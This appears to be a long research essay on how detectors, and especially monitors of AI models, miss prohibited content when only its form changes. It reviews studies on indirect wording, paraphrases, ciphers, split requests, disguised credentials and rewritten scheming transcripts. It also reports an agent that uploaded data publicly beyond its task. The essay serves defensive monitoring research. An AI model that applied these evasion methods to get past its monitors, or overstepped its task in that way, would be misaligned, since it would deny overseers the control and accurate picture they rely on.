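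An antivirus detector that treats unreadable content as malicious can flag many harmless programs. A packer compresses or encrypts a program, which unpacks itself when it runs. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) found packing in about 75% of malicious programs and in up to 50% of harmless ones, whose makers use it to protect their code from copying. At those rates, packing adds only about 0.6 units to the match weight. If one program in a thousand is malicious, finding that a program is packed raises the probability that it is malicious from 0.10% to 0.15%.

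Many antivirus tools nevertheless treated packing as strong evidence of malice. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows, packed them with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus tools. More than ten tools flagged 564 of the 613. Training a classifier on both harmless and malicious packed programs helped only partly. It did fairly well on familiar packers, but for the three packers the researchers single out, leaving the packer out of the training data led to false positive rates between 43% and 83% on programs packed with it. When they encrypted whole programs, the classifier could not separate harmless from malicious ones at all.

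Having people review an upload does less harm than denying it, but it takes time. Suppose a company's agents propose 100,000 uploads a day and the monitor cannot read 3% of them. At two minutes each, reviewing those files would take 100 hours a day. If the monitor can unpack or rebuild 90% of them itself, the work falls to 10 hours.

A company controls how its own agents work, so unlike a college, it can also require them to send plain files or standard archives wherever possible. Unreadable content then becomes rare in harmless work, so it is stronger evidence when it does appear, and reviewing it takes less effort.

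### How suspects alter their identities

Some people in police databases really do try to defeat record linkage. For *Automatically Detecting Deceptive Criminal Identities* (2004), Wang, Chen and Atabakhsh worked with an experienced detective on the 1.3 million records of the Tucson police. They extracted 372 records of 24 suspects, each with one real identity and several false ones. The table gives the number of suspects who used each kind of alteration, worked out from the published percentages. (The article sometimes describes these as shares of records, but they correspond to whole numbers out of 24.)

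| Alteration | Suspects, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| False first name or false surname | 15 |
| Changed, dropped or invented middle initial | 15 |
| False Social Security number | 14 |
| Name that sounds similar | 10 |
| One part of the address changed | 8 |
| First name and surname both false | 7 |
| Shortened or lengthened name | 7 |
| First name and surname swapped | 2 |

Most of the lies were close to the truth. In 65% of the false dates of birth, only one of the day, month and year was wrong, and 96% of the false Social Security numbers differed from the real one by at most two digits. Nobody changed more than one part of an address.

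This would help anyone designing a matcher, but the sample probably exaggerates it. A suspect who had successfully changed every detail would appear in the database as two unrelated people, and the detective would have had little chance of connecting them. People also have a reason to stay close to the truth, because they must remember what they said. Police officers repeat questions hoping that a suspect will forget a false answer. An AI agent can keep a perfect record of its false answers, so it has less need to keep them simple.

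The matching program compares names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and addresses. It compares names using both edit distance and Soundex, and tries the first name and surname in both orders to catch swaps. For the other fields it uses edit distance alone. Each field gets a disagreement score between 0 and 1, and the program combines the four scores as a normalised Euclidean distance, which with equal weights is their root mean square. Equal weights don't reflect that an exact match on a Social Security number is far stronger evidence than an exact match on a birthday.

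Wang, Chen and Atabakhsh tested the program on 120 other records, belonging to 44 suspects. On 80 of these, a threshold of 0.48 gave the best accuracy, 97.4%, with both error rates at 2.6%. On the remaining 40, the accuracy was 94%, and every error joined two different people, so the program missed no true match. (The researchers call these errors false negatives, reversing the usual terms.) But the test was small, every record was complete, and the detective had confirmed that every one was deceptive. A real search would be much harder. If 2.6% of non-matching pairs scored below the threshold, comparing one new record with all 1.3 million would produce about 34,000 false matches.

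*Automatically detecting criminal identity deception* (2006), by the same researchers, addressed the practical problems. Their adaptive version accepts records with missing values and can search millions of records. They report that it was much more efficient than the earlier method, with little loss of accuracy, and that it found both deliberate deception and honest errors at a second agency.

No comparison of personal details can identify a suspect who has falsified them all. Wang, Xu and Chen (2006) make this point in *Using social contextual information to match criminal identities* and propose also using the suspect's social connections. Finding new associates takes a suspect much longer than inventing a new name. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2007) found in *Complex Problem Solving* that adding social connections improved matching, especially when many personal details were missing.

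### Classification as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up a weight for each word, much as a linkage program adds up weights for fields. The spammer gains something from every message that gets through but loses something with every change to it, since an altered advertisement may sell less. The spammer's best reply is to find the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the smallest total loss, and to make them only if that loss is less than the gain.

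Retraining the filter on recent messages does not fully solve the problem. Methods for data that drift over time assume that the drift has nothing to do with the filter, but here the filter causes it. Dalvi and colleagues instead have the filter work out the spammer's reply in advance. For each message it receives, the filter considers which original messages the spammer would have turned into this one:

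m-probability after disguise = total m-probability of all the originals that would end up in this form

The total includes an original that the spammer would send unchanged. The u-probability stays the same because honest senders do not adapt their messages to fool the filter.

For the credential monitor, 50.4% of prohibited actions show all three signals, and 5.6% show the first two but contain no credential that the scanner recognises. This second form scores 5.8. If every agent in the first group rewrote the credential to avoid the scanner, 56% of prohibited actions would take the second form, and its score would rise to 9.1. A scan that finds nothing would no longer subtract 3.3 units, because a disguised credential would give the same result.

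A monitor should treat an undisguised credential as a possible part of a prohibited action, because agents can leak credentials by accident. Taken literally, the calculation also rules this out, since an opponent would always disguise the credential.

Dalvi and colleagues tested their method on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list. They set the spammer's gain at 20 for each message that got through. The table gives results for a filter that treats blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as letting spam through.

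| What the spammer can do | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not tested |
| Add words, at a cost of 1 each | 481 | 93 |
| Add words, at a cost of 0.1 per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replace words with synonyms, at a cost of 1 each | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter almost completely cancelled the effect of added words. It helped less against synonyms, probably because a synonym replaces an incriminating word, whereas an added word leaves it in place. The improvement did not come from blocking more legitimate mail, since the anticipating filter blocked at most one legitimate message and the ordinary filter blocked two.

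These results show the benefit of anticipating an opponent who behaves exactly as predicted. They assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. Dalvi and colleagues acknowledge that real players would have only rough estimates. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call such perfect knowledge unrealistic and instead study how an opponent could learn about a classifier.

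The game did not stabilise in further rounds either. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail, the filter stopped counting them as evidence of legitimacy, the spammer dropped them, and the filter began counting them again. The anticipating filter still did better than the ordinary one in every round, but a monitor's designer should expect to keep revising the weights.

One result from the paper is useful even without a full model of the opponent. Dalvi and colleagues prove that the spammer will leave a message unchanged if:

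excess of the score over the threshold > gain × largest reduction in score per unit of cost

For example, suppose getting a message past the monitor is worth 20 units of effort to an opponent, and no change lowers the message's score by more than half a point per unit of effort. A message that scores more than 10 points above the threshold is then not worth disguising, because getting it below the threshold would take more than 20 units. A designer can seldom control what an opponent stands to gain, but can choose features that are hard to change.

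### Features that are costly to change

Suppose the opponent in the credential example gains 20 from a leak, and rewriting the credential reduces that gain by 1. Sending it only to an approved destination would reduce the gain by more than 20, because the outsider would not receive it. So would avoiding the file of credentials, if the agent has no other copy to send. The opponent therefore still gains only if it limits itself to changing the wording, and under the original weights that cannot lower the score below 5.8, which is enough for review. A designer can test any monitor the same way, by removing the evidence an opponent could change with little loss and checking whether the rest would still trigger a review.

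A feature can also be harder to change in one direction than in the other. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) rates the cost of increasing and decreasing each feature separately, as negligible, low, medium or high. An agent can easily read twenty irrelevant files, for instance, but it cannot copy a secret file without reading it.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, studied this idea in detectors of malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the file from doing harm. In one detector, eight of the 6,087 features were conserved. When they used a standard statistical method to choose the eight most useful features, only three of those chosen were conserved. Some features, such as whether a file names an author, separate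 past cases well only because attackers have not bothered to change them, and an attacker can do so at once.

They then had a program repeatedly alter 100 malicious files, checking each time that the file still did harm. The original detector withstood these changes for 16% of the files. Retraining it on simulated disguises raised this to 62% when any feature could change, and to 87% when the conserved features stayed fixed. Retraining on the attacking program's own output raised it to 96%. But against a different attack, most detectors retrained on that output caught none of the disguised files, while those trained with conserved features caught them all.

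A detector that used only the conserved features withstood the first attack completely, but it was much worse at ordinary detection. With the threshold set to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. Flagging every PDF that contains JavaScript code would have the same problem. JavaScript occurs in 86% of the malicious files and 4% of the harmless ones, so if one PDF in a thousand were malicious, only about 2% of those with JavaScript would be.

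A conserved feature is also only as reliable as the detector's way of measuring it. In another test, Tong and colleagues wrote the names of certain PDF components in an alternative encoding. The files still contained those components, but one detector looked for their usual spelling, so it caught nothing when it used only its conserved features. A detector trained on all its features, with the conserved ones held fixed during training, still caught 98%. Monitors of AI agents face the same risk if they identify a destination or a deletion only by searching the text of a command.

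One alternative, which Caper also uses, is to observe what an agent does. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) records the requests that an agent, and every program it starts, make to the operating system. Its fixed rules flag four kinds of event: reading secrets, changing files outside the workspace, running untrusted programs or gaining extra privileges, and contacting unlisted hosts. If an agent runs a script that uploads private keys, the agent's own log may contain a single ordinary command, but the system record contains the requests to read the keys and open the connection.

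To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues planted harmful instructions in skills, which are packages of guidance and scripts that agents consult. They ran each of five types of attack five times with the instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 runs. The rules flagged 14 of these and raised no alarm in the 32 runs where the agent did not carry it out. All four misses came from one type of attack, in which a script added an outside address to a project's settings for sharing code. The change stayed inside the permitted workspace, and the agent sent nothing to the address during the run. Adding such an address is harmful in some tasks and routine in others, so the event alone is not enough to tell whether it is harmful.

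The main objection to relying on features that are hard to change is that legitimate work often shares them. Programmers delete files, read credentials and send data to new places for good reasons. The 32 runs without an alarm covered only five tasks, and another of Bühler and colleagues' experiments suggests that contact with outside hosts is common. With one model, the agent contacted an outside host at least once on 31 of 77 ordinary tasks. A rule against unlisted hosts would flag many of these tasks unless somebody first listed the hosts each one needed.

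An unusual destination can also indicate a problem when nobody intends harm. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the right data but uploaded it to a public website without permission, solely to get a web address it could cite. The destination was evidence that the agent had exceeded its task, but confirming this required comparing the upload with the user's request.

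The objection is decisive against a monitor that denies every action with a suspicious destination or effect. It is weaker against a monitor that uses the destination or effect to choose which actions to examine, then compares those actions with the user's request. *Telling FIBS* (2026) takes a similar approach, instructing its AI monitors to expect legitimate exploration and reading, to "judge actions and their consequences", and to look for anything outside the scope of the task.

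## How much do AI monitors lose when only the form changes?

To measure the effect of form alone, a researcher has to express one request or action in several ways and count how often the monitor's verdict changes. The monitor's overall miss rate can't isolate this effect, because prohibited items that differ in wording usually differ in content too. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 used this method or came close to it.

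### Blunt and indirect versions of one request

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request had a blunt version that stated the harmful aim outright, a direct version that stated it plainly and an indirect version that only implied it. One version was the original, and a language model wrote the other two. Two people checked a sample of 100. One judged that all three versions asked for the same thing in 97% of cases, and the other in 100%. They often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, so the most reliable comparison is between the indirect version and the other two.

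Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, an openly available model, and counted a request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. It refused the blunt form of 344 requests but answered a softer form. An indirect request might be milder than the original, and the model would then be right to answer it, so two automatic graders compared the answers with the original requests. For 297 of the 344, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

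Seven monitors then classified the same requests. Four were guard models that read the text, and the other three read Gemma's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Two of those three were probes, small classifiers trained to recognise harmful requests. The third, Latent Guard, compares a request's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages.

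| Monitor | Indirect requests flagged | Direct requests flagged | Blunt requests flagged | Missed, of the 344 the model answered only in softer wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 43% | 79% | 94% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45% | 94% | 99% | 259 |
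| Latent Guard | 44% | 72% | 87% | 261 |

Every monitor flagged fewer requests as the wording became softer, while the model answered more of them. The monitors were also more likely to miss the requests that the model answered. Qwen3Guard missed 60% of all the indirect requests, so it would have missed about 204 of the 340 that the model answered if its misses were independent of the model's. It missed about 252. The attention probe would have missed about 187 but missed about 265. A company that relies on both the model's refusals and a monitor therefore gets less protection than their separate failure rates suggest.

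The AUC largely hides this problem. The attention probe had an AUC of 0.92 on indirect requests, but at its working threshold it caught only 22% of the ones the model answered. The AUC averages over all thresholds, most of which would produce far more false alarms than a real service could accept.

A looser threshold helps some monitors a lot. Letting WildGuard flag 10% of harmless messages instead of 1% cut its misses from 177 to 39 of the 344 requests. Llama Guard 3 still missed 272 at the 10% rate, and few services could accept blocking one in ten harmless messages.

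Combining monitors rarely helped. On its own, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344. Karne tried pairing monitors and flagging whatever either one flagged. Each monitor then needed a stricter threshold to keep the pair's false alarms at 1%, and the best pair missed 163. All seven together missed 184. Averaging two monitors' scores beat the best single monitor for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133. As with Kohli's panel of judges, the monitors tended to make the same mistakes.

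### Why bluntness counts as evidence

To test the cause inside Qwen3Guard, Karne calculated the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect versions of the same request. Adding this difference to the activations for other indirect requests, without changing their text, raised the share that the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, but a difference calculated only from harmless requests in blunt and indirect wording raised the share to 96%. This suggests that the guard treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm, although the experiment covered only one guard and one way of altering it.

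Match weights show how a monitor could come to behave this way. Suppose that 80% of the harmful examples in a guard's training data are blunt, compared with 10% of the harmless ones. Blunt wording then adds 3.0 units to a request's score, and its absence subtracts 2.2. These weights are correct for the training data, but rewording a harmful request so that it is no longer blunt lowers its score by 5.2 units even though it is just as harmful. If blunt wording were equally common in both groups, m would equal u and the weight would be zero.

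Karne's proposed training works on this principle. Karne trained Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 in their indirect form. After each kind of training, Karne reset the threshold so that Qwen3Guard flagged 1% of ordinary messages. The last column shows results for harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to "kill" a computer program.

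| Examples used in training | Answered indirect requests missed | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless questions with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 58% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three wordings | 2% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings | 11% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
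| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 12% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

In the second and third rows, the training data also included ordinary harmless messages. When only the harmful requests came in three wordings, the guard caught nearly all of them but learnt to treat indirect wording as suspicious. Replacing the ordinary messages with harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of those false alarms. The guard still reacted to alarming words, because they had appeared almost entirely in harmful examples. The training in the last row roughly halved that problem.

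A more obvious remedy made the guard miss more harmful requests. Karne added 1,350 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, taken from a benchmark that tests whether monitors and models refuse too much. With the harmful requests in their original wording, this raised the share of indirect harmful requests that the guard missed from 58% to more than 96%. The added prompts were mostly indirect and all harmless, so the guard learnt to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety.

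The fall from 76% to 11% probably overstates what the training would achieve elsewhere, because the same language model reworded both the training and the test requests, and the guard may have learnt that model's style. On 24 other sets of harmful prompts, training on both harmful and harmless rewordings raised the guard's average detection rate from 44% to 55%. For prompts that use persuasion, detection rose from 8% to only 36%.

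### Verdicts that flip between paraphrases

Much smaller changes can also alter a verdict. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, studied guard models that judge a chatbot's replies. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, so the second refusal counted as unsafe. The second contains the word "unsafe", but neither gives harmful help.

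One study tested six guard models, two sizes from each of three families, on replies and automatically generated paraphrases of them. A flip means that at least one paraphrase of a reply received the opposite verdict.

| Guard's score for the original reply | Replies with a flip, across the six guards |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or more) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| In between | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or less) | 36% to 75% |

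The last row matters most to a monitor's designer, because it means that a reply the guard scores as clearly unsafe often has a paraphrase that it would let through. But these figures are not miss rates, because a single changed verdict in a set of paraphrases counts as a flip, so larger sets produce more flips. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, about 40% of sets of ten would contain a flip.

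Some of the paraphrases also changed the meaning. The same model wrote them and decided which to keep, and on a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected most of the equivalent pairs. In one published example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still allows people with permission to enter, so a guard may be right to score the two differently.

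Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to be consistent. For each set of paraphrases, they calculated one target score and trained the guard to move its scores for the whole set towards that target. This needs no human labels. Using the average score as the target greatly reduced flips, but it did so by pushing scores towards "safe", and the guards became less accurate on a separate benchmark. The researchers then chose a lower target when a few paraphrases scored as much safer than the rest, so that those few would not raise the scores of the whole set. This cut the guards' average flip rates by 45% to 81%. Accuracy rose by one to three percentage points for five guards and hardly changed for the sixth.

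A guard can be consistent without being accurate, since one that called every reply safe would never flip its verdict. Training improved consistency most in the smaller ShieldGemma model, cutting its flip rate from 35% to 6.5%, but the model still classified only about 49% of the benchmark's replies correctly afterwards.

The training did not carry over reliably to new styles either. On paraphrases in styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, all six guards flipped less often than before on replies they had confidently called unsafe, which reduced misses. But three of the six flipped more often on replies they had confidently called safe, which increased false alarms.

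### What the reader understands

Any guard model can read a paraphrase, because it is still in ordinary language, but it may not be able to read encoded text at all. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, tested whether a probe could recognise harmful requests written in five simple ciphers. They trained the probe on the activations of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters, while it processed plain text.

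The probe had an AUC of 0.999 on plain text. Its AUC fell to about 0.60 on the ciphers, little better than guessing, because the model could not read them. The researchers fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers, as an attacker might, and attached the same probe without retraining it. The probe's AUC on the ciphers then rose to as much as 0.9885.

A probe relies entirely on the model's activations. If the model cannot decode a cipher, the probe cannot detect the hidden request, but the model cannot follow it either. Once the model can follow the request, the request's meaning affects the activations and the probe can detect it. A separate monitor has to decode the text itself, and a small guard model may be unable to read something that a stronger agent reads easily. This gap can widen each time a company upgrades its agent but keeps the old monitor.

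The connection does not help when an agent only passes something on. An agent can forward an encrypted file it cannot read to someone who can, and a probe on the agent would find nothing suspicious in the contents. The monitor still has to hold back such a file until it gets a readable version.

A model can understand a harmful request without recognizing it as harmful. Gemma must have understood the indirect requests in the earlier experiment, since it gave usable answers to them. Karne measured how strongly Gemma's activations indicated harm, on a scale where ordinary messages have a standard deviation of 1. Latent Guard flags anything above 2.1 on this scale. The indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. A probe on the same model misses such requests too, because the activations that fail to trigger a refusal also fail to trigger the probe.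 A separate monitor could avoid this problem in principle, but Karne's four text guards had much the same weakness.

A probe whose AUC recovers to 0.9885 can also still miss cases at a realistic threshold. On other data, an earlier type of probe had an AUC of 0.974, and the new one caught 36% more harmful exchanges with 1% false alarms. The earlier probe therefore caught at most 74% of them, despite its high AUC. The new probe does better by averaging the eight most suspicious stretches of text instead of relying on the worst one, so an isolated technical term is less likely to raise an alarm. He and colleagues acknowledge that their attackers did not adapt to the probe. A model trained to keep its activations looking harmless would be a harder test.

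### Judging a reply together with its request

Some replies are unreadable only because the monitor lacks their context. "Yes, the second one" means nothing without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers exploited this in an earlier Anthropic system, which used separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's reply. One kind of attack scattered the harmful request in pieces, so no part of the input looked dangerous. In the other, the model disguised its reply, sometimes so that it made sense only to someone who had read the request.

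The researchers replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and then checks the reply in context as the model produces it. They tested this system and its successors by paying people to attack them. The attackers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model.

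| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

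Judging the reply with its request roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but two discoveries are too few for a firm comparison. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the new one's favour about one time in four. Combining the three newer systems, which all judge the whole exchange, gives better evidence. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, and the gap between that rate and the older system's would arise by chance only about one time in 20. This calculation still assumes that the discoveries are independent, and the systems protected different models.

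The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than its predecessor, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cascade. A smaller classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The cascade kept the vulnerability rate the same and reduced the cost 5.4-fold, although a more efficient second classifier alone accounts for a threefold reduction. Experts working outside the reward programme later used automated tools and a great deal of effort to find strategies that worked on all the questions.

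In the production system, a linear probe on the protected model takes over the first stage and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then adds the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the classifier's. Both scores are log odds, so this is close to adding match weights. Using weights that add up to 1, rather than 1 each, makes some allowance for evidence that the two scores share.

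The researchers ran this system on real conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it affect the replies. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those were presumably real attempts to obtain dangerous information, so the false positive rate should be no higher than about 0.05%, far below the 1% that Karne allowed.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe and separate classifier worked well together, whereas few of Karne's pairs improved on the best single monitor. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, they found that the probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. They had also trained both parts on the same narrow subject, so neither made the combination worse. (They chose the weights on the same attacks they used for testing, which slightly inflates the combination's results, but equal weights did nearly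 as well.) Whether a second monitor helps seems to depend on the pair and the change of form, so a designer has to test the combination.

### What a disguise costs the attacker

Writing in a disguised form can make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult four-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in plain form, but only 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that broke up the request and disguised the reply. Guessing would give 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

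These losses in the model's ability correspond to the penalty for each change in Dalvi and colleagues' game between a filter and a spammer. An attacker who wants reliable instructions for a difficult procedure gains less from a model that makes many more mistakes. But the two attacks reduced the model's ability by very different amounts, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that preserve more of it. Fine-tuning a model to use a cipher, as He and colleagues did, might reduce the loss.

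A designer should not count on this loss of ability to deter leaks of short secrets or requests for simple harmful tasks. A model needs its full ability to solve a hard scientific problem, but not to copy a password in another form. Indirect wording also seems to reduce the model's ability only a little, since Gemma gave harmful answers to most of the requests that it answered only in softer wording.

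### Training a monitor against an attacker

Unlike the training methods described so far, adversarial training uses variants produced by searching for the monitor's weak points. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn (2026) used this method in *Adversarial Training Makes Scheming Monitors Harder to Evade*. Their monitor reads a transcript of an agent's work, including its tool calls, and rates it from 0 to 10 for scheming, which means pursuing aims that the agent hides from its user. They trained an attacker model to rewrite flagged transcripts so that the scheming was harder to see, then trained the monitor on the rewritten transcripts it missed.

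The researchers took transcripts that both the original monitor and the new one had flagged, and asked six other language models to rewrite them to look harmless while preserving the scheming. The new monitor was substantially harder to deceive than the original, even though none of the six models had taken part in its training, though one was the model from which the researchers had built their attacker. The new monitor was also harder to deceive in new domains, and it was modestly better at ordinary detection of scheming.

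This test nearly isolates the effect of form, because it starts with cases that both monitors already catch. For the same reason, it doesn't cover schemes that neither monitor recognises. The six attackers also worked from instructions and had not trained against the new monitor. An attacker that did might find new weaknesses, as the spammer kept finding new replies in Dalvi and colleagues' game. This work took place at Apollo Research, whose programme, *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026), is to find ways of spending $10 million to $100 million on computing to produce extremely good monitors for coding agents.

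In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained models to judge whether a user was seeking help with a cyberattack, then asked the same models whether an AI agent had done anything dangerous. The models improved 75% as much as they would have if trained directly on agent transcripts. Training on requests that contained instructions aimed at the monitor also made the models more resistant to similar instructions in an agent's messages. This transfer is useful because real examples of dangerous agent behaviour are scarce.

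The same training could make a monitor ignore its instructions. After learning to detect cyberattacks, one model also flagged chemical harm and misinformation, although its instructions mentioned only cyberattacks. Rewording the question did not affect its performance, but when Martin and Roger asked instead whether the user was French, it still answered "yes" to conversations about cyberattacks. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected both faults and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task.

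### Comparing the studies

These results measure different things, so they do not give a single figure for how much monitors lose. Karne counts missed requests, whereas Pinneri and Louizos count sets of paraphrases with at least one changed verdict. The rate of 0.00885 vulnerabilities per thousand queries counts successful strategies, and its denominator includes all the attackers' failures and experiments, so it does not mean that the exchange classifier catches 99.999% of harmful requests. The choice of test cases can matter more than the choice of monitor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

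The comparisons within each study are more informative. Training on varied forms usually reduced misses, but it often caused new errors where the training examples were one-sided. Karne's guard began to flag harmless indirect requests when its training data contained too few of them, three of Pinneri and Louizos's guards became less stable on safe replies in unfamiliar styles, and Martin and Roger's model flagged subjects outside its instructions. Developers who train a monitor on new forms of prohibited content should also train it on harmless content in the same forms. They should then measure false alarms on that harmless content separately, because setting a threshold on ordinary traffic will not reveal them.

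Most of this evidence concerns conversations. Only Merkelbach and Hobbhahn rewrote agents' transcripts, and they changed the record of actions instead of having an agent carry out the same action in several ways. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, but nobody tested those actions in a second form, so that figure does not measure the effect of changing form. For action monitors, the closest evidence is still the test of Caper, which addressed the opposite problem of the same command being harmless in one project and destructive in another.

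## Which errors can no monitor avoid?

Training on varied forms reduced misses in most of those studies, but no amount of training can remove every error. Some harmless and prohibited items look so alike that any rule that flags the prohibited ones also flags some harmless ones. Sometimes the monitor's input lacks the deciding fact. No general method can answer some questions about what a program will do, even for someone who has the whole program. A designer needs to know which limit caused an error because a longer transcript might supply a missing fact, which a better model cannot do, but it would not provide a general method for predicting what programs will do.

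### When harmless and prohibited items look alike

Consider one particular appearance that an item can have to a monitor, such as a combination of signals or an exact text. Suppose that a share p of harmless items and a share q of prohibited items have this appearance. If the monitor flags it, the false positive rate rises by p. If the monitor lets it through, the miss rate rises by q. One or the other must happen, so the two rates together rise by at least the smaller of p and q. Adding this up over all possible appearances gives a floor:

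false positive rate + miss rate ≥ sum of the smaller shares

Statisticians usually write the floor in terms of the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between p and q, ignoring their signs. The distance is 0 if the two groups look exactly alike and 1 if no appearance occurs in both. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, and the shares in each group add up to 1, so:

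false positive rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − total variation distance

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) proves this for any two distributions and shows that a monitor achieves the minimum error by flagging every appearance that is at least as common among prohibited items as among harmless ones. This is a likelihood-ratio rule with a single threshold, closely related to Fellegi and Sunter's rule.

The credential monitor described earlier has three signals, so an action can have eight possible appearances. With the invented values given there, the smaller shares add up to 4.6%, which is the lowest possible sum of the two error rates. The best rule reaches this floor by flagging 0.2% of harmless actions and missing 4.4% of prohibited ones. If every agent disguised the credential so that the scanner never recognised it, the floor would rise to 12.9%. Better weights could not lower it, because it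 is already calculated for the best use of the three signals.

Many monitors produce a score instead of a few signals. Suppose the scores of harmless items follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of prohibited items follow the same curve shifted to the right. The table shows what happens as the gap between the two averages shrinks.

| Gap between the averages | Lowest possible sum of the two error rates | Missed at 1% false positives | False positives if the monitor misses 25% |
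|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.6% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 13.4% | 25% | 1% |
| 2 | 31.7% | 63% | 9% |
| 1 | 61.7% | 91% | 37% |

With a gap of three units, the threshold that flags 1% of harmless items is 2.33. This is 0.67 below the average prohibited item, so on a normal curve the monitor misses 25% of prohibited items. If unfamiliar wording reduces the gap to one unit, the same threshold is 1.33 above the average prohibited item, and the monitor misses 91%. To miss only 25% again, it would have to lower the threshold to 0.33, which would flag 37% of harmless items instead of 1%.

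Real scores seldom follow such neat curves, and a change of form usually affects only some prohibited items. If the gap fell to one for a fifth of them and stayed at three for the rest, the monitor would miss 38% of all prohibited items at a 1% false positive rate. That average would not show that the monitor missed nearly all of the affected items.

### Why a canonical form adds no evidence

Putting the input into a canonical form cannot push the two curves apart again for an ideal monitor, which already makes the best possible use of everything it receives.

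Suppose one way of writing a command occurs in 5% of harmless actions and 1% of prohibited ones, and another occurs in 1% of harmless actions and 5% of prohibited ones. A monitor that distinguishes them lets the first through and flags the second, which adds two percentage points to the sum of its error rates. If a canonical form merges them, the merged form occurs in 6% of each group, so it adds six points whether the monitor flags it or not. Merging is harmless if both ways of writing the command favour the same conclusion equally strongly, but it never reduces the lowest achievable sum of error rates.

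Information theory has a general version of this rule, the data processing inequality, which holds that transforming data cannot increase the information they contain about their source. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) argues that the inequality gives misleading results in practice because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

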